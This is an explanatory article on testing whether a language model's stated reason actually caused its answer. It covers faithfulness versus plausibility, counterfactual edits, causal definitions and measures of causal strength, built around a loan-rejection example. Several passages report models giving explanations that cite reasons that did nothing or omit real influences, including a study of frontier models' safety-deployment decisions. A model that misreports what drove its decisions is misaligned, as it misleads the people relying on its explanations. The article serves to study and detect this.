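# How to test whether a model's stated reason made a difference to its answer

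## What a test of a stated reason can and cannot show

People who use a language model to make or recommend a decision often ask it to explain its answer, and it usually gives a reason. A stated reason is the consideration that a model names, before or after its answer, as why it gave that answer. This consideration may have shaped the answer or played no part in it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to account for the outputs of machine learning systems, have built tests to find out which, mostly by changing something and running the model again. The tests look for difference-makers, which are things whose presence, compared with their absence, changes the answer or its probability.

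Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application. The model rejects it and writes, "because the income is low (A) and the credit history is short (B)". A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. The bank therefore runs the model many times on four versions of the application and counts the rejections.

| What the application shows | Probability of rejection |
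|---|---|
| Low income and short credit history (A and B) | 0.95 |
| Low income, long credit history (A only) | 0.90 |
| Adequate income, short credit history (B only) | 0.90 |
| Adequate income, long credit history (neither) | 0.10 |

If the bank starts from the original application and raises only the income, the probability of rejection falls only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.90. If the credit history is already long, the same change lowers it from 0.90 to 0.10. So a test of whether the low income mattered can give very different results for the same model, depending on the credit history.

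### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the answer, and plausibility is how convincing it sounds. A loan officer would accept a low income and a short credit history as grounds for refusing a loan, so the model's explanation is plausible even if the applicant's postcode decided the answer. Conversely, a model that rejected people for their first names, and said so, would be giving a faithful explanation of a bad decision.

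There are reasons to expect language models to do better on plausibility than on faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers optimise models to write coherent and helpful text, and that models tend to agree with the people they talk to. A model also produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to a record of how it reached that answer. Readers often find an explanation persuasive even when the answer it defends is wrong, so they are poor judges of faithfulness.

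Making an explanation look better can make it less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined explanations in which a model edits an input to change its decision, and counted an edit as faithful if the decision did change. Larger models produced more faithful edits. But when a prompt guided the model with rationales, its edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that humans pick out, yet they changed the decision less often.

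In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, the philosopher Sam Baron (2023) makes a related distinction between perceived and genuine understanding. An applicant who finds the bank's explanation satisfying has perceived understanding. Baron argues that genuine understanding requires true beliefs about what caused the output. Ratings of how good an explanation sounds cannot establish that those beliefs are true, and nobody can observe the decision process directly. Every test of faithfulness is therefore a proxy that rests on assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses, and different proxies can give different results.

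### Observing and intervening

Suppose the bank keeps logs, and 900 of the last 1,000 rejections mention low income. The logs show that the mention and the rejection occur together, but not that low income causes the rejections. A model that had learned from thousands of bank letters that rejections usually mention income would produce the same logs, whatever caused its rejections.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write the order of events as two equations, here with slightly simpler symbols:

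Y = f(X, U₁)

Z = g(X, Y, U₂)

X is the prompt, Y the answer and Z the explanation. U₁ and U₂ stand for all other inputs, such as the model's general tendencies and the randomness in its choice of words. Y feeds into Z but not the reverse, so an explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot have caused the answer. The low income could have, because it is part of X, which feeds into Y. When the reason comes after the answer, the test should therefore examine the fact that the explanation cites.

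If a model writes its reasoning before it answers (its chain of thought), that text can influence the answer. A request for an explanation can also affect the answer if it is in the prompt from the start, even though an explanation written afterwards cannot. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking for explanations changes how accurately models answer. A bank that asks for reasons in one version of the application should therefore ask for them in all four.

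Comparing real applicants does not show whether income affected the model's decisions. Applicants with low incomes may also tend to have short credit histories and to live in different places, so any of these could explain a higher rejection rate among them. An intervention avoids this problem by setting a fact, a text or an internal state to a chosen value while leaving the rest of the system alone. For example, the bank can change only the income figure in one application and run the model again.

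Baron applies the philosopher James Woodward's definition of causation to machine learning models. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all the other variables are held at some value. Low income meets this definition because changing the income moves the probability of rejection by 0.05, even with the short credit history left in place. The definition sets no minimum size for the change, so this small shift qualifies, as does the drop from 0.90 to 0.10. Measuring the size of the difference is a separate task. A variable that meets the definition is one cause of Y, and there may be others.

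The result of the test can depend on what the tester records. Suppose the bank ignores the probabilities and records only which answer is more likely. Raising the income in the original application leaves the answer at "reject", and so does lengthening the credit history, but changing both turns it into "accept". Baron calls a factor "part of a cause" if it does nothing alone but belongs to a group that jointly changes the output. Baron takes holding the other variables fixed to mean leaving them at their actual values, here the short credit history. On that reading, low income is a cause of the rejection when the bank records probabilities but only part of a cause when it records just the more likely answer, even though the model is the same. The wording of the definition, however, allows the other variables to be held at any value. Low income then still counts as a cause, because raising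 the income turns "reject" into "accept" when the credit history is long.

### What a tester can change

A tester can change the cited fact in the input, the written reasoning, or the model's internal state, meaning the numbers the network computes between prompt and answer. Each intervention tests something different. Suppose the loan model writes a paragraph about income before rejecting the applicant, and the bank finds that deleting the paragraph doesn't change the decision. The low income may still have caused the rejection without depending on the paragraph. Cheah and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, whether the explanation reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the text of the explanation.

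The most direct way to test whether a cited fact affected a model's answer is to change that fact in the input. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model received six short profiles and a question about which of two films had the director who died later. It chose one film, and its stated reason for rejecting another, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence of about the same length in the same place, the model kept its original choice.

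On this item, the stated reason looks like it made a difference, and Rastogi accepts that it did. For the study as a whole, Rastogi concludes that whether the stated reason caused the original decision remains unknown. Asking again produces a second decision, and the added sentence could affect that decision even if its absence had not affected the first. This worry seems right but limited. With the randomness switched off, Rastogi repeated 1,264 questions unedited and got the original choice every time, so asking again did not by itself change the decision. The remaining uncertainty is about the edit, which may act through something other than its content, for example by drawing attention to the profile that contains it.

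Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests based on altering the input do not suit language models' explanations of their own answers. The same prompt can produce different answers, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it absorbed in training. For example, it may still assign a sentiment to a text after someone has removed every word that expressed one. Repeating runs and comparing the results with those of harmless edits largely addresses the first two problems. Reliance on training is a weaker objection than it seems, because if a model attributes its answer to certain words and gives the same answer without them, that is evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

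### Two kinds of failure

A stated reason may have had no effect on the answer. A second loan model might reject low-income applicants at the same rate whatever their credit history, but still add "and the credit history is short". An explanation can also omit something that influenced the answer. A third model might cite only income and credit history, even though its rejection rate drops sharply whenever the bank changes the postcode. Cheah and colleagues derive both failures by combining two yes-or-no questions: whether a change to the input altered the answer, and whether the explanation mentions that change.

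| | Explanation mentions it | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| It changed the answer | Accurate report | Influence left unstated |
| It did not change the answer | Stated reason that did nothing | Accurate omission |

Cheah and colleagues give the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. When asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Suppose that adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation would now mention the secrecy, while one that mentioned only generosity would leave out what changed the answer. Cheah and colleagues also note that some earlier tests consider only changes that altered the answer. Such tests can detect unstated influences, but they can't detect a stated reason that had no effect on the answer.

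Both failures occur in recent models. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) had GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. When the stated probability of a problem was raised to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Presenting the evidence as a report that the model could search for, instead of as scattered background records, reversed 48% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. The models mentioned that change in their explanations only 20% to 68% of the time.

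Tafveez deliberately picked cases where a change could matter, so the results show that a feature *can* govern a decision, but the percentages do not estimate how often either failure occurs in general. Changing the presentation also required some rewording of the probability and severity information, and a new number is easier to mention than a new way of framing a document. Still, the mismatch occurs in both directions within a single experiment, so it is hard to explain by saying that models mention too much or too little.

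Unstated influences are harder to find because the tester has to guess what to change. The bank can confirm that income and credit history both matter without ever thinking to test the postcode. In the loan table, the model still rejects 10% of applicants who have neither of the cited faults, and the four numbers don't explain why. Baron describes a bank that rigs its search for explanations so that race never appears in the results. The reasons the bank gives the applicant are all real causes of the rejection, but the applicant never learns that race was also a cause, which is the one fact that would be grounds for a complaint.

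### Whether a difference-maker is the model's reason

Some philosophers would object to calling any of this a test of *reasons*. Rust can cause a bridge to collapse, but it is not the bridge's reason for collapsing. To these philosophers, a reason explanation gives the consideration in light of which someone acted. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want AI systems to supply explanations of this kind. In their example, hiring software ranks a Black woman last, and the manager who decides whether to follow the recommendation needs to know the reasons behind it to be responsible for the outcome. Zerilli argues that an explanation in the everyday language of beliefs and aims is often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified, provided the explanation tracks what the system does.

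Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both positions and argues that XAI methods fail on either of the two main accounts of what a reason explanation is. On the causal account, a person's reasons are states that cause or dispose them to act, and that involve taking something to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the causal states of an opaque model could ground such an attitude. On the interpretative account, a reason explanation must accurately show why the decision seemed right to the decision-maker, who must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff holds that opaque models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. He also warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on such systems too much.

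Graff's argument is about XAI methods in general. Unlike most of the systems those methods explain, a language model will answer the question "why did that seem right?" in fluent prose. The objection still applies, because the interpretative account requires an accurate answer and fluency guarantees only a plausible one.

The better reply is that the tests do not depend on the claim Graff denies. To test the loan model's sentence, the bank has to establish only that the low income made a difference to the rejection, not that the model took low income to count in favour of rejecting anyone. This narrower claim is causal, and Graff concludes that causal explanations suit the outputs of XAI better. But an applicant could easily hear the model's "because" as a report of what the model cared about, which a successful test does not establish.

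Not everyone accepts that models lack reasons. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) tries to explain neural networks with a formal theory of reasons, and *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree. The latter's standard is weak, requiring only that in at least some alternative situation the system could recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. The loan model does act otherwise, since its rejections fall to 10% when the income is adequate and the credit history is long. Graff would dispute that it *recognises* anything in those applications, and the four probabilities are compatible with either view.

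## Turning a stated reason into a yes-or-no counterfactual claim

"Because the income is low" names a fact (the low income) and gives it as the ground for an answer (the rejection), but it does not tell the bank what to compare them with. A test also needs a contrast, which is the alternative that the tester puts in place of the cited fact. If the application shows an income of 20,000, the bank could change the figure to 30,000 or to 90,000, or delete the line altogether, and the model might reject one of these versions and accept another. Written out in full, the claim to test might be:

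*The model rejects the application with an income of 20,000, and would not have rejected it if the income had been 60,000 and everything else had stayed the same.*

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, show how much the contrast can matter. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by typing a 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. If the contrast is that Bob types the right code, the bomb exploded because he ran. If the contrast is whatever Bob would have done had he stayed, his running did not cause the explosion, unless he knew the code. The bank faces the same problem. The model would probably approve the loan at some income, so a bank that keeps trying figures until one works learns only that such an income exists. The test is much more informative if the bank chooses the contrast before running the model.

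### Dependence and difference-making

The but-for test asks whether the answer would have been different had the cited fact been absent. Lawyers use it to establish what caused a harm, and the philosopher David Lewis built an account of causation on a formal version of it in 1973. On Lewis's account, an event E causally depends on an event C when two conditionals are true:

If C had occurred, E would have occurred.

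If C had not occurred, E would not have occurred.

On Lewis's theory, when C and E both happened, the conditional "if C had happened, E would have happened" is automatically true. That leaves only the but-for claim to check, which is that E would not have happened without C. Lewis evaluates such claims by looking at the possible situations without C that are most similar to the actual one. Changing one figure in a loan application and leaving the rest alone is a practical way to construct such a situation.

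*An Analysis of Difference-Making* (McHugh, 2024) starts from a more general idea: A makes a difference if there is some sentence D such that D holds if A is true, and it is not the case that D holds if A is false. If D is "the model rejects the application", this is close to Lewis's test. But D could also be "the probability of rejection is above 0.92". In the original application, raising the income lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.90, so the low income makes a difference of this kind even though rejection is still the more likely answer. (The next section covers how to measure the size of such differences.) A makes a difference *to the answer* only if there is such a D that is about the answer.

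As it stands, the definition is trivial because D can be A itself, so every fact makes a difference. For example, "the income is low" is true if the income is low and not true if it isn't. McHugh fixes this by replacing A with its negation wherever A appears in D before checking the second half. "The income is low" then becomes "the income is not low", which is true when the income is not low, so the trivial difference disappears. A sentence like "the model rejects the application" stays the same because it doesn't contain A.

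The second half of the definition has a wide version, "it is not the case that D holds if A is false", and a narrow version, "D is false if A is false". Suppose the bank counts any income above 40,000 as adequate, and the model rejects an applicant at 45,000 but accepts the same applicant at 60,000. An adequate income then guarantees neither rejection nor acceptance. If "if" means "in every such case", the low income satisfies the wide version, which requires only that an adequate income not guarantee rejection, but fails the narrow version, which requires that it guarantee acceptance.

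McHugh proves that the two versions are equivalent, given mild assumptions about conditionals, such as that "if A then C" and "if A then not C" are never both true. The versions agree about which relations count as difference-making, but they can disagree about a particular D, as in the example, because the proof allows a new D to be used. Here the new D could be "the model rejects at every income of this kind", which is true of low incomes and false of adequate ones. A bank that has settled on "the model rejects" as its D still has to say whether it means that some adequate incomes would change the answer or that all of them would.

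The philosopher Carolina Sartorio proposed that if C caused E, then, had C not occurred, its absence would not have caused E. McHugh shows that, under the same assumptions, this condition too is equivalent to the definition above. Suppose Sartorio's condition holds and the low income caused the rejection. Let D be "this income caused the rejection". D is true of the low income, and its counterpart is false of the adequate income, so the low income made a difference. Conversely, suppose causes always make some difference D. If the low income caused the rejection, D's counterpart does not hold when the income is adequate. It would have held if the adequate income had caused the rejection, so the adequate income would not have caused it.

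Sartorio designed the condition for cases like this one from the philosopher Ned Hall. An engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train reaches the station either way. Flipping the switch did not cause the arrival, and the condition explains why, because flipping and not flipping are related to the arrival in exactly the same way. A loan model could work like this if it applied one set of rules to low incomes and another to adequate incomes, and both sets led to rejection.

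### What "because" adds

A "because" statement can pass the but-for test and still be false. *On the Nature of Reasons* (McHugh, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who is 30 and orders wine where the legal drinking age is 18. "Bob was allowed to order wine because he is over 12" sounds wrong, yet it passes the but-for test, since Bob would not have been allowed to order wine if he had been under 12. The statement fails because being over 12 isn't enough to be allowed to order wine, as many people over 12 are still under 18.

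On McHugh's analysis, "E because C" is true when C is true, C is sufficient to produce E, and the absence of C is not sufficient to produce E. To check whether C is sufficient, the bank keeps the cited fact and changes other facts, whereas the but-for test changes the cited fact and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the loan model had written "because the applicant earns less than a million". Raising the income above a million might well turn the rejection into an acceptance, but the bank would also find many applicants who earn less than a million and get their loans, so earning less than a million isn't sufficient for rejection.

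McHugh separates reasons from causes by adding an optional element of belief. Samara goes into a bakery for a croissant, sees none and buys a muffin. There are no croissants because the baker is ill, but she doesn't know that. The baker's illness caused her to buy a muffin, but it was not her *reason* for buying one. The tests in this section cover only the part of a reason claim that "because" expresses. Showing that a model believed anything about its own decision would take other evidence. Graff objects to describing these as tests of reasons, and that objection applies to the belief element.

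### When more than one reason is enough

If the bank takes the more probable answer in each cell of the loan table as the model's answer, neither A nor B passes the but-for test, because the model still rejects the original application after either change alone. But the model accepts it after both changes, so the bank would be wrong to conclude that the applicant's finances had nothing to do with the rejection.

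This is overdetermination, in which two or more reasons are each enough for the answer, so removing one changes little. A failed but-for test can therefore mean either that the cited fact is irrelevant or that something else is enough without it. The bank can often tell which by removing the other suspected reason first. Once the credit history is long, changing the income flips the answer, whereas changing an irrelevant fact would still do nothing.

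In preemption, by contrast, one thing brings about the outcome, and a backup would have done so otherwise. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. Almost everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break and Billy's did not, although neither throw passes the but-for test.

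A loan model could produce the same pattern. Suppose it checks the income first and checks the credit history only if the income is adequate. It rejects the original application on income without checking the credit history. Its answers to the four versions would be identical to those of a model that always checks both. The bank therefore cannot detect preemption by editing the application and recording the answers, and needs evidence about the model's intermediate steps.

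McHugh deals with preemption by requiring that C actually *produce* E, meaning that a chain of events runs from C to E in which each event would not have happened when it did without the one before. Such a chain runs from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle, but not from Billy's. In the loan model that checks income first, a chain runs from the low income to the rejection, so on this account "because the income is low" is true and "because the credit history is short" is false.

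### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Lewis tried to handle backups by allowing C to cause E through a series of steps, each depending on the one before. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, argue that this does not always work, because some effects do not depend on their causes even indirectly. Their own definition keeps the but-for test but allows the tester to apply it in altered circumstances. It starts from structural equations, which state how the value of each variable depends on the values of others. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the simplified loan model has the equation

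Reject = max(A, B)

so it rejects if either fault is present. A set of facts is then a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **Actuality.** The facts and the outcome both occurred.
- **Change under a contingency.** There is a permitted way of fixing some of the other variables such that changing the facts changes the outcome.
- **Minimality.** No smaller part of the set meets the other two conditions.

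Minimality excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Without it, if lighting a match caused a fire, then lighting a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. A model's explanation can also contain irrelevant details, and a later section covers how to test for them.

The definition has three versions, which differ in what "permitted" means. In the original and updated versions, the tester may set the other variables to values they did not actually have, subject to restrictions. So the bank may suppose that the credit history was long. The answer then depends on income, so the low income counts as a cause of the rejection. By the same reasoning, the short credit history also counts as a cause.

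The restrictions are needed to exclude irrelevant facts, and the original ones were too loose. Suppose one man loads a gun for a second man, who doesn't shoot, while a third loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. Under the original version, loading the unused gun counts as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. The updated version excludes it by requiring that the outcome still occur when the tester makes only some of the supposed changes. If the third man doesn't fire and the second still does nothing, the prisoner lives, even though the second man's gun is loaded.

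Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced these restrictions with a simpler rule under which the tester may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The bank can no longer suppose that the credit history was long, so the low income alone is not a cause. The low income and the short history together are a cause, and each is *part* of that cause, which agrees with Baron's verdict on the same kind of case. If the model had rejected only applicants with both faults, each fault would have passed the ordinary but-for test and counted as a cause under all three versions.

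The modified version distinguishes a model that needs both faults from one that needs only one, while the other two versions call A and B causes in both cases. Halpern counts this in its favour, but concedes that calling each factor a cause outright is arguably a merit of the older versions. Halpern holds that no proof can settle which definition is right, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. For a bank reporting its results, "part of a cause" seems the more useful verdict because the reader learns from it that fixing the income alone would not have changed the answer.

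The choice of version also affects whether a stated reason of the form "A and B" can be a cause as a whole. Under the original version it never can, because minimality always reduces a cause to a single fact. Under the updated version, a cause can contain more than one fact. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) shows this, correcting Halpern and Pearl's earlier claim that it couldn't. Under the modified version, a joint cause is the normal result when two facts are each enough on their own, as in the loan example.

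Preemption can be handled by adding variables for the steps in between. For the model that checks income first, the equations are:

Income check fails = A

History check fails = B, provided that the income check has not failed

Reject = either check fails

In the original application, the income check fails and the history check never runs, so the history check does not fail. The bank may hold "the history check does not fail" fixed because it is true of the original application. If the bank then raises the income, neither check fails and the model accepts. The low income is therefore a cause by itself, even under the modified version. The short credit history is not, because holding actual facts fixed never makes the answer depend on it. As Halpern and Pass summarize the idea, A causes B if A passes the but-for test given some other true fact.

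Adding variables can also change a verdict without any new evidence. Halpern considers a forest fire that a lightning strike and a dropped match were each enough to start. With only those two variables, each is part of a cause under the modified version. But with extra variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, each is a cause by itself. Halpern defends this by arguing that anyone who includes such variables must care how the fire started. In a test of a language model, though, the bank would need some way to measure how a rejection came about. Otherwise it could turn the low income from part of a cause into a cause just by redrawing its diagram.

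### Which facts would have been enough

The bank might want to know which facts guarantee the rejection, rather than which changes would undo it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, develop a theory of this for classifiers with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no decision. A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. The original application has two sufficient reasons for rejection, the low income and the short credit history. The *complete reason* joins all the sufficient reasons with "or", here "the income is low or the credit history is short".

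A fact is *necessary* if it appears in every sufficient reason. Neither fault does, so the rejection has no necessary facts. For decisions of this kind, a fact is necessary if and only if it passes the but-for test, meaning that changing it alone changes the decision. Changing two necessary facts at once may leave the decision the same. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that says yes if X, Y and Z are all present, or if Z is present without X and Y. When all three are present, removing X or Y alone turns the yes into a no, but removing both leaves it at yes. It is worth testing facts both one at a time and together, because single edits can miss overdetermined reasons and joint edits can miss necessary ones.

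Darwiche and Hirth permit the word "because" only when a decision has exactly one sufficient reason. By that standard, it is false that the model rejected the original application "because the income is low", although the low income is enough for a rejection. The bank may say that the model would reject the application *even if* the income were adequate, because the credit history is short. This rule seems too strict as an account of how people use "because", but it is useful for writing up results, since the applicant learns about the second obstacle from the "even if" statement.

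Sufficiency is also harder to establish than a but-for claim. Darwiche and Hirth can compute sufficient reasons because they have the whole decision function in a form that a program can search, which nobody has for a language model reading free text. The bank has seen that a low income leads to rejection with both a short and a long credit history, but very large savings might outweigh the low income. A tester who claims that a fact is sufficient should therefore list the other facts they varied.

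Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, connects sufficiency to the question of what an applicant should do. In one example, a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is refused. If savings stay the same, the applicant needs an income just above 100,000. But a higher income also raises savings, so an income just above 85,000 is enough. Beckers proposes stating in the explanation which variables are assumed to be free from interference.

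When a tester edits the income line of a prompt, the savings line stays the same, so the test gives the figure of 100,000. That figure is right for finding out what the model responded to, but wrong for advising the applicant. Beckers proves that if no input affects any other, the various kinds of sufficiency are the same, and so are the various kinds of counterfactual dependence. Testers who only want to know about the model can therefore ignore these distinctions, as long as they don't pass their results on as advice.

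Beckers places actual causes between sufficient and counterfactual explanations. Roughly, a fact *rather than* some alternative is an actual cause if it belongs to a minimal set of facts that was enough for the outcome, and the alternative could not have taken its place. Suppose an applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. The bank would approve this loan whatever the income was, so the income fails the but-for test. But an income of 250,000 is enough for approval without any savings, and 200,000 is not. Earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is therefore an actual cause of the approval, which matters to someone who plans to spend their savings. By the same reasoning, having a low income rather than an adequate one is an actual cause of the rejection in the original loan example.

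This definition can conflict with Sartorio's condition. In another of Beckers's examples, a firm hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy objects to religious candidates and Cindy to irreligious ones, so nobody gets the job and religion never changes the outcome. Beckers counts a religious candidate's religion as a cause of the rejection, because it led Billy to object. But by the same definition, an irreligious candidate's lack of religion would have caused a rejection through Cindy, and Sartorio's condition rules out both being causes. The example has the same structure as the train and the switch, yet here it is much harder to accept that religion had nothing to do with the outcome. A bank checking for discrimination should therefore not treat an unchanged answer as proof that there was none, and should also examine whether the attribute contributed to the answer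 by some path.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, classify explanations of how a decision could have been different. They start from nine axioms, which are properties one might want such explanations to have, and show that different combinations lead to five types. They call a reason "sufficient" if it is enough to *avoid* the decision, whereas Darwiche and Hirth use the word for a reason that is enough to guarantee it. The table applies the five types to the original applicant and to one with an adequate income but a short credit history.

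| Type | What it picks out | Low income, short history | Adequate income, short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Facts that every rejected application shares | None | None |
| Local necessary | Facts of this application whose replacement, by any other values, changes the decision | Low income together with short history | Short history |
| Global sufficient | Facts that prevent rejection in any application | Adequate income together with long history | Adequate income together with long history |
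| Sceptical sufficient | Facts that this application lacks and that prevent rejection in any application | Adequate income together with long history | None |
| Credulous sufficient | Facts that this application lacks and that would change the decision here | Adequate income together with long history | Long history |

The applicant with an adequate income would get the loan if they had a long credit history, so a long history is a credulous sufficient reason. It is not a sceptical one, because the model still rejects people with a long history and a low income.

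Amgoud and Cooper also prove that some combinations of axioms are impossible. In particular, no method can always find an explanation that consists only of facts about the case and guarantees a different decision whatever replaces them. In one of their examples, a program suggests the cinema for a friend who likes reading, on a freezing day. It would suggest the beach on a hot day, but still the cinema on a mild one. On the same freezing day, it would suggest the mountains if the friend preferred skiing, but still the cinema if the friend preferred climbing. Neither the cold, the reading, nor the two together is a local necessary reason. "Because it is freezing" is true if the alternative is a hot day but not if it is a mild one, so a test of that reason has to specify the alternative.

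According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing programs for generating counterfactual explanations produce credulous sufficient reasons. These programs search for a similar case that gets a different decision and report what differs. This can help a rejected applicant decide what to change. But when a model has already given "because the income is low" as its reason, the tester must check that particular fact against a chosen contrast, and a program that selects its own changes may never test it.

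## Measuring how much difference a reason makes

Once the bank has chosen a fact to test and a contrast to put in its place, it can run both versions many times and count the rejections. This gives the probability of rejection with the cited fact (p₁) and without it (p₀). For the low income in the original application, they are 0.95 and 0.90. This effect could be considered small or large, because raising the income prevents only five rejections in every hundred runs but doubles the number of approvals, from five to ten.

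### Seven formulas

Philosophers, psychologists and statisticians have proposed many ways to combine these probabilities into a single measure of causal strength. *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* (Fitelson and Hitchcock, 2011) surveys the proposals and what each one measures, and *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (Sprenger, 2017) lists the seven below. In the formulas, p is the probability of rejection across all the bank's runs, and c is the share of those runs that include the cited fact. The last three columns apply each formula to the loan example, assuming half the runs include the fact.

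| Measure | Formula | Income raised, history short | Income raised, history long | Both faults removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | p₁ | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Suppes | p₁ − p | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Eells (probability difference) | p₁ − p₀ | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Galton | 4c(1 − c)(p₁ − p₀) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Lewis | p₁ / p₀ | 1.06 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Cheng (causal power) | (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
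| Good | log [(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)] | 0.69 | 2.20 | 2.89 |

Good's formula looks unlike Cheng's, but the two always put causes in the same order, so Sprenger treats them as versions of one measure.

A high conditional probability does not show that the cited fact made a difference. For the low income in the original application, the probability is 0.95, but the model rejects almost as often without it. A model that rejected everybody would have a p₁ of 1 for every fact in every application, including the applicant's name. *Causal relevance of conditionals* (van Rooij and Schulz, 2022) gives the example "If it was sunny in Berlin yesterday, there are COVID casualties in Brazil today." The second half was almost certain anyway, so its probability given the first half is high, but the sentence is misleading because the weather in Berlin has nothing to do with casualties in Brazil.

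Sprenger thinks conditional probability measures whether a cause is enough for its effect, not how much difference it makes. In one case of preemption, an assassin poisons the king's wine while a reliable backup stands by with a gun. The poison makes death nearly certain, so p₁ is close to 1. But the backup would almost certainly have killed the king anyway, so the probability difference is close to 0.

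Suppes's measure also depends on how many runs the bank does with each income. If the credit history is long and the bank does 100 runs with a low income and 50 with an adequate one, the measure is 0.27. If the bank swaps the two numbers of runs, the measure is 0.53, although the model is the same. Sprenger rejects the measure because causal strength should not depend on how an experimenter divides the sample. Galton's measure also varies with the split, but less. It is 0.71 for either of these uneven splits and 0.80 for an even one.

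The remaining measures can rank two effects in opposite orders. A fact that raises the probability of rejection from 0.90 to 0.95 has a causal power of 0.5 and a probability difference of 0.05. One that raises it from 0.10 to 0.40 has a lower causal power, 0.33, but a larger probability difference, 0.30. A bank that ranked its model's reasons by importance could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the formula.

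### Where causal power comes from

The psychologist Patricia Cheng developed causal power to explain how people infer causes from what they observe. As Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, defines it, the power of a cause is the probability with which it produces the effect when it is present. Nobody can observe this directly, because something else may produce the effect at the same time. Cheng, Novick and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Four Psychological Asymmetries in Causal Reasoning*, list four assumptions that make it possible to calculate, here in terms of the loan:

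- The low income and the other causes of rejection act independently.
- The other causes can produce a rejection but cannot prevent one.
- How strong a cause is does not depend on how often it occurs.
- The model never rejects without a cause.

The calculation also requires that the other causes be equally common whether or not the income is low. An edit that changes only the income line meets this condition.

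Let q be the power of the low income, and let b be the probability that the other causes produce a rejection. Without the low income, only the other causes can produce one:

p₀ = b

With the low income, either can. The probability that at least one of two independent events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen:

p₁ = q + b − qb

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

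p₁ − p₀ = q(1 − b)

and since b equals p₀,

q = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The division corrects for the runs in which the model would have rejected the application even with an adequate income. With a short credit history and an adequate income, the model rejects 90 applications in 100. A low income can change the outcome only for the other 10. It turns 5 of them into rejections, so its power is 0.5.

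If the model always rejects without the cited fact, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Cheng gives the example of a doctor who scratched Cheng's back in many places and put a different food on each scratch. Hives appeared at every spot because Cheng was allergic to scratches, so the doctor learned nothing about the foods. Similarly, if a loan model rejects every applicant with a past bankruptcy, the bank cannot use those applicants to find out whether a low income can cause rejections. The probability difference for these applicants is correctly 0, but it is easy to misread as proof that the model ignores income.

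A fact that makes rejection less likely, such as large savings, needs a different formula. Its preventive power is (p₀ − p₁) / p₀, the share of rejections it prevents.

### When reasons do not act independently

Under Cheng's assumptions, low income should have the same power regardless of credit history. In the loan example, its power is 0.5 with a short history and 0.89 with a long one, so at least one of the assumptions is false. The first, that the two faults act independently, is the most likely to be false.

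The second fault adds less than it would if it acted independently of the first. Suppose each fault had a power of 0.89 regardless of the other, and everything else produced a rejection 10% of the time. The model would then approve the original application only when none of these produced a rejection, which has a probability of about 0.90 × 0.11 × 0.11, or 0.011. The bank would see about 11 approvals in 1,000 runs, but it sees about 50.

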